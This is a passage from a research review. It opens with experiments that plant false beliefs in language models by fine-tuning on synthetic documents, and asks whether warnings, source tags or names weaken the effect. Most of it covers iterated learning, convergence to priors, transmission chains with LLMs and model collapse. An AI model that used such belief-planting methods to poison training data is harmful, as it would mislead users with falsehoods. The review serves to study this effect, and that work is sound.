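These experiments differ from next-token training on the web in ways that could exaggerate the effect. In the work by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents concerned a single claim. Their 20 million tokens would make up one part in 500,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set, and thousands of unrelated pages would separate one document about cakes from the next. A model trained on the same story in almost every batch can reduce its loss by making the story more likely in every context.

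Ordinary training text also contains pages that a model would predict badly if it held a false belief. A model that predicted Ed Sheeran's name in every account of the 2024 race would do badly on real sports reports, which name Noah Lyles. It would have to learn which accounts are likely to contain each name. Readers of the negation experiments raised Harry Potter as a counterexample, because models are trained on an enormous amount of text about him and still identify him as fictional. However, many pages outside the stories describe him as a character in a series of books, so the example doesn't show that labelling the stories themselves as fiction would have been enough.

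Mayne and colleagues have informally described a test in which half of the documents told a story as true and the other half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more absurd claims ended near zero, so clear denials can outweigh an equal number of assertions. Real falsehoods may be in a similar position if enough pages contradict them in plain words.

Retracted scientific papers could provide a natural test, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a notice. In rough early trials, the researchers found cases in which a model repeated a retracted paper's findings but reported the retraction when asked directly about the study. They could not tell whether it had learned the findings from the version with the notice or from earlier copies without it.

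Fine-tuning a model on one false fact may also make it worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an imaginary substance called orrenite were real or fictional. Models trained on the false fact in the usual way got worse at this, while models trained with the fact inside a tag kept most of the ability. What looks like belief in a planted claim may therefore be partly a general readiness to treat unfamiliar things as real.

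Two other objections have less support. One is that researchers usually train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, but Mayne and colleagues found that the results hardly changed with the size of that set, up to the largest they could test. The other is that the effect might disappear in larger models, but Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones held planted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones. The learning rate remains a serious concern, since Sutradhar and Roger found that it could determine whether a fact stayed tied to its context.

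### Reconciling warnings with source tags

Models most likely use some signs of reliability and neglect others because the signs differed in how much they helped to predict text during training. A random tag became useful because other text repeatedly confirmed one source and contradicted the other. The invented newspapers gained influence in the same way. The warnings on the Sheeran story had no such support from other text. A person understands from their wording that the warnings should affect belief, but next-token training may teach a model to use them that way only if doing so helps it predict later text.

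If this explanation is right, models should learn to heed warnings after training on many labelled stories alongside other text showing the stories were false. Mayne and colleagues tested this on a small scale and got mixed to negative results. Either their test was too small or a record of accurate warnings is not enough, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues set two equally common versions against each other, which makes even a slight preference visible. In the main experiments with warnings, thousands of new documents all contained the same version of the story. If 10,000 documents are enough to plant a plausible claim, a warning that cut the influence of each document to a quarter might not change the result when there are 40,000 of them. The notices that Slocum and colleagues added did weaken absurd claims, which take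 more documents to plant.

Changing the names of people and institutions made no difference even on tests where belief was well below its maximum, so an excess of documents can't fully explain why the names had no effect. The documents came from the same program and told the same story whichever names they contained, and nothing else in the fine-tuning text gave the famous names a better record than the invented ones. A respected name may have had a good record in the original training text, but in these experiments that record did not carry over to a new claim.

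## What repeated transmission does to content that is easy to learn

Nearly all the experiments so far end after a model has learned from a body of text. But text that models write can also become training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) points out that machine translation already accounts for a substantial part of the multilingual text there. If each model learns partly from the output of earlier ones, a preference that is barely noticeable in one model might grow over several generations.

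Researchers who study the evolution of language call this process iterated learning. Each learner learns from what the previous learner produced, much as children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves. Researchers first studied the process to explain why human languages are so regular, but the reasoning applies to anything that passes from learner to learner.

### Invented languages passed from person to person

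Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, asked volunteers to learn an "alien" language that had a written name for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a coloured shape in motion, such as a blue triangle moving in a spiral. The volunteers were arranged in four chains of ten people, and the first person in each chain received random strings of syllables as names. Each person studied the names of about half the pictures and then named all 27. Their answers became the language that the next person studied. None of the participants guessed that they were part of a chain, and they thought they were copying the language as well as they could.

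The languages became much easier to learn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between one person's names and the previous person's fell by an average of 0.75 from the start of a chain to its end. Some later participants named every picture exactly as their predecessor had, including pictures they had never studied.

They could do this because the languages had lost most of their words, shrinking from 27 names to between two and five by the end. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that moved in a spiral, while names for bouncing objects depended on their shape. A newcomer could learn this system from a few examples, but it had no way to distinguish a red spiralling square from a blue one.

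In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues kept only one picture for each name in each person's training data, so a language could no longer become easier to learn by using one name for several pictures. The languages still became easier to learn, with the error falling by 0.43 on average, and they ended with 12 to 23 different names. In one chain, the names came to consist of three parts, for colour, shape and motion, with a single exception.

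The filter served as a substitute for the need to be understood. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Kirby and others as confirming that chains need this pressure. In that study, languages became too simple to be useful without communication, but developed reusable parts when communication was included. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* similarly predicts that words and constructions will spread if they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication.

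Guo and colleagues cite an experiment that can show what happens to a correct belief, unlike those with alien pictures, whose names are neither true nor false. Each volunteer learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another, and their guesses then trained the next person. Each chain of volunteers began with a rising straight line, a falling one, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. After nine people, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line. These included most of the chains that began with a falling line, where an easy wrong answer had replaced the relation that the first person was taught.

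### The convergence theorem

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up if the learners reason perfectly. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any evidence. After seeing data $d$, the learner calculates the posterior, the updated probability of each hypothesis $h$:

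$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

In the simplest version, the learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. All learners share the same prior and know how hypotheses produce data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

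The main step of the proof is short. Suppose a teacher holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data then occur exactly as often as the learner would expect before seeing any, and averaging the posterior over those data gives back the prior:

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

A chain that has reached the prior stays there. Chains that start elsewhere move towards it because every learner applies the prior again, while the original data enter only once. This does not happen if learners cannot change hypothesis. For example, if two languages have nothing in common and speakers never make mistakes, every learner adopts the teacher's language.

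Take two hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner receives one observation, which points to the teacher's hypothesis 90% of the time and to the other one 10% of the time. After an observation that points to the first hypothesis, its posterior probability is 0.54/0.58, or 0.931. After one that points to the second, it is 0.06/0.42, or 0.143. If the teacher holds the first hypothesis, the learner will adopt it with probability

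$$0.9 \times 0.931 + 0.1 \times 0.143 = 0.852$$

If the teacher holds the second hypothesis, the learner adopts the first with probability 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222. The table gives the probability that a learner holds the first hypothesis in two chains, one starting with each hypothesis.

| Position in the chain | Original teacher held the first hypothesis | Original teacher held the second |
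|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.759 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.640 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.594 |

By the tenth learner, almost no trace remains of what the original teacher believed. If the second hypothesis is true and the chain begins with someone who knows this, the fifth learner is already more likely to believe the first hypothesis, simply because learners find it slightly more plausible.

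Giving each learner more evidence slows the chain but doesn't change where it settles. With three observations per learner, the two probabilities become 0.958 and 0.062, so each learner nearly always agrees with the teacher. The chain still settles at 0.6, but it takes seven learners instead of two to get more than halfway there from the second hypothesis. An experiment on a single generation could easily miss a preference that determines the outcome of a long chain.

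Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior everything that affects how easily a learner arrives at a hypothesis, such as memory limits, the learning method and knowledge of other subjects, so a prior in this sense need not be innate or arbitrary. If that other knowledge supports the truth, the chain can move towards the truth, which is roughly what Kelly expects of language models. The theorem implies only that the chain moves towards whatever the learners already favour.

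### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example with one observation, that observation determines which one a learner adopts, because it moves the probability of the first hypothesis to either 0.931 or 0.143. Each learner then disagrees with the teacher 10% of the time, whichever hypothesis the teacher holds, so the probability that a learner holds the first hypothesis settles at 0.5 and the preference for that hypothesis has no effect.

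Now suppose that half of the observations fit both hypotheses equally well. A learner who receives one of these must rely on the prior alone, and always picks the first hypothesis. A pupil whose teacher holds the second hypothesis now adopts the first 55% of the time, and a pupil whose teacher holds the first adopts the second 5% of the time. By the formula that Griffiths and Kalish derive for this case, the long-run probability that a learner holds the first hypothesis is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.917.

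The chain would reach the same figure for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. Even if learners considered the first hypothesis only 51% likely before seeing any evidence, about 92% of learners in the chain would eventually hold it. If they instead picked at random according to the posterior, the figure would stay at 51%. A slight preference can therefore become a large majority, but only when the evidence often fails to settle which hypothesis is correct.

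Griffiths and Kalish note that choosing the likeliest hypothesis is equivalent to choosing the one with the shortest description in a suitable code, and that some researchers interpret gradient descent as a method of this kind. The leap-year rules show how this could affect a true but complicated statement. The popular rule and the full rule disagree about only three years in every 400. Suppose each learner sees 20 random years and adopts the shorter, popular rule unless one of those years contradicts it. Even if the teacher knows the full rule, the learner will adopt the popular one 86% of the time. That learner will then teach the next one that 1900 was a leap year, so the rest of the chain cannot recover the correct rule.

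If each learner saw 1,000 years instead of 20, the full rule would be lost only about once in 1,900 generations. Language models see far more text than the people in these experiments, which helps keep common exceptions from being lost. Rare exceptions can still be lost, like the full leap-year rule when each learner sees only 20 years.

### Retelling and guessing by language models

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the first transmission chain experiment in 1932, and researchers have since used the method to study what people remember and pass on. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield applied it to ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They took stories from five earlier studies of people and had ChatGPT retell them repeatedly, each time from its previous version. Like people, ChatGPT tended to keep details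 that were negative, social, threatening, biologically strange or consistent with gender stereotypes.

Anthropologists call these content biases, and none of them depends on whether a detail is accurate. They may come from how often such details appear in the training text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is widespread there, and a model that had learned which details stories usually contain would tend to keep them. ChatGPT's training after next-token prediction may also have contributed.

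In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used chains to estimate GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any evidence. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps without changing the model's parameters, so the chains could reveal only what GPT-4 had already learned. On tasks about causes, proportions and everyday quantities, its answers settled into patterns resembling people's. The human results for causes and proportions were available only as published graphs, so the researchers compared these by eye.

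In another task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's probability of landing heads. A program then simulated ten flips with that probability and gave GPT-4 the new results for its next estimate. The chains began with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but the estimates drifted until most were close to 0% or 100%.

A learner with no preference for one-sided coins would also drift towards them if it just repeated the proportion of heads in the flips it was given. Ten flips of a fair coin might give six heads, the next ten might give seven, and once all ten are heads, the estimate can never change. On average, the quantity $p(1-p)$, which is highest for a fair coin and zero for a one-sided one, falls by a tenth at each step, so after 12 steps it is at 28% of its starting value. The coin experiment therefore shows how a chain can lose a correct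 starting value in a few steps, but not that GPT-4 has a strong prior for one-sided coins.

Ren and colleagues (2024) connected the theorem to language models more formally. According to Guo and colleagues, Ren's team proved that if a model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, learning repeatedly from its own output steadily amplifies its existing biases.

What counts as easy can differ between networks and people. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews experiments in which networks develop their own codes to describe objects to each other. People shorten the words they use most, but the networks used long messages even for common meanings, because long messages are easier to tell apart and nothing penalised their length. When researchers added a length penalty, the codes became closer to human languages in this respect.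 Periodically resetting the networks' parameters, so that new learners had to pick up the code, was the most reliable way to get messages built from reusable parts.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people, pairs of Llama 3 70B models and mixed pairs learn random names for coloured shapes and then use them in a guessing game. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate, but the model pairs' languages were less varied and more often reused the same name for different things. Mixed pairs developed languages closer to those of human pairs. The languages were used repeatedly within each pair but not passed to new learners, so the results show a difference in preferences more than the effect of a long chain of transmission.

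### Small preferences over several generations

A model that only matches the frequencies in its training data does not favour any answer as text passes from one model to the next. If it learns from 70 pages that give answer A and 30 that give answer B, and then writes 100 pages, about 70 of them should give A. Rare answers can still disappear by chance. If 1% of the training pages give an answer, there is a 37% chance that none of the model's 100 pages will include it, in which case a new model trained only on those pages could not learn it. If the model writes 1,000 pages instead, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

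Sampling answers from the model can add a bias at this stage. Suppose that A starts with 60% of the pages and that every model learns the frequencies in its training text exactly, with no bias towards either answer. If each model writes the next one's training text at a temperature of 0.8, A's share rises to 78% after five generations and 98% after ten, and it would rise by the same amount if A were false.

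A learner's preference would also compound over generations. In Krestnikov's experiments with scattered errors, the largest of his main models gave each correct solution about 1.4 times the weight of a wrong one. He tested only one generation. If every later model trained on the previous one's output and applied the same weighting, correct solutions would grow from half of the text to 67% after two generations, 86% after five and 97% after ten.

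This calculation assumes that errors stay scattered, but models' own errors may not. In the addition experiment in *Self-Improving Transformers*, a model's own errors did more harm than random ones, apparently because they had something in common. If errors followed a single rule, the weight would be about 1, and a longer chain would give true claims no advantage. A preference for formal prose would also compound along the chain, so a false claim written like a newspaper article could become more likely relative to a true one written like a novel.

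### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models learn from text that models wrote. Vanmassenhove summarises the best-known work on it, by Shumailov and colleagues, as showing that improbable events disappear first and that models then converge on highly probable text. Translation systems usually turn the English word "president" into the masculine French *président*, although the feminine *présidente* exists. When she and others repeatedly trained such systems on their own output, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished altogether because it was rare, even though it is correct French.

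Guo and colleagues tested whether collapse follows the pattern that iterated learning predicts. They fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. This model produced 50,000 new passages, which became the training text for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with 7 billion parameters. Each generation began with a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next.

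The table shows two of their measures for LLaMA-2. The first is the share of regular forms, such as "walked", in a set of 200 English verbs. The second, which they call compositional systematicity, is a correlation that is higher when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. The last column shows results from a version in which a larger model scored the passages and only the highest-scoring 70% passed to the next generation.

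| Generation | Regular verb forms, no filter | Systematicity, no filter | Systematicity, best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Verbs became more regular throughout, and the same happened in German and Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. By the third generation, the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung", whereas "went" still appeared in 94% of the appropriate places after ten generations.

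The verbs are the best evidence in this experiment that a learner's preference can grow. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which favours forms that are already common. "Wrung" is much more common than "wringed" in ordinary English, so temperature alone should have preserved the irregular form. The models probably applied the general past-tense rule once they had too few examples of the exception. The original model had already learned that rule from human text, so the preference came partly from its earlier training.

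Other results are easier to explain without a preference. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety after ten generations, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Chance losses and a temperature below 1 would both have this effect. Guo and colleagues reply that the order of loss closely matched a curve from research on people. They add that constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine.

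They emphasise that systematicity rose before it fell, because ordinary accounts of collapse predict only a decline. They think learning first makes the language more orderly and then, with no need to communicate, removes distinctions that a reader would need. To check that the rise was not just the removal of noise, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already completely regular. Systematicity rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The fall is clear, but such a small rise only weakly supports the claim that learning first makes the language more orderly.

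The researchers also measured the exponent that describes how quickly word frequencies drop from the most common word to the rarest. It fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which they interpret as a narrowing of vocabulary. But a lower exponent by itself means that frequencies are more even, so this result doesn't clearly support their interpretation.

None of these measures tests whether what the models wrote was true. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which output became less varied but stayed correct, so collapse need not make a model wrong about everything. Rare or irregular truths are most at risk, and compression doesn't favour them either.

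### What limits the drift

The filter in the last column of the table kept systematicity high and slowed the spread of regular verbs. The larger model scored each passage on whether it could answer questions from the text, whether the statements were consistent with one another, and whether a summary preserved the meaning. Keeping a random 70% of the passages instead left systematicity at 0.33, about the same as with no filter, so the benefit came from choosing passages by these scores.

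This filter corresponds to the need to be understood in the experiments with people. But it does little to favour true content, because a false story can pass all three tests by being consistent, easy to summarise and full of clear answers to questions about it.

Fresh evidence from outside the chain also limits the drift. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners hear only from earlier learners. Suppose instead that a fixed share of learners in their two-hypothesis example get their observations directly from the world, and that 10% of those observations are again misleading. Suppose also that the second hypothesis is true. The table gives the probability that a learner late in the chain holds the false hypothesis, which has the higher prior.

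| Share of learners who observe the world | One observation each | Three observations each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A tenth | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| All | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Even a little fresh evidence now prevents the chain from ending at the prior. This evidence helps more when each learner receives more observations, because those who learned the truth pass it on more accurately.

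Fresh text limits helpful preferences as well as harmful ones. If each model in a chain gave correct answers 1.4 times the weight of scattered errors, the correct share would approach 100% with no fresh text. If half of each generation's text were new human writing in which correct and wrong answers were equally common, the share would level off at about 67%. If only a tenth were new, it would level off at about 89%.

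Some direct evidence for this comes from language models. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and others, in which adding model-written text to the existing human text, instead of replacing it, prevented collapse. Guo and colleagues compare this effect to that of a diverse population of speakers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report a suggestion, from a reply to Shumailov's work, that the need to express something specific might also stop models from converging on a few uninformative sentences.

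Human text is only a partial substitute for observing the world, because many people write what they have read elsewhere. If 70% of the new human-written pages on a subject repeat a myth, adding new pages to each generation's training data pulls the models back towards repeating the myth 70% of the time. The new text keeps rare words and minority opinions from disappearing, but it also keeps supplying the myth.
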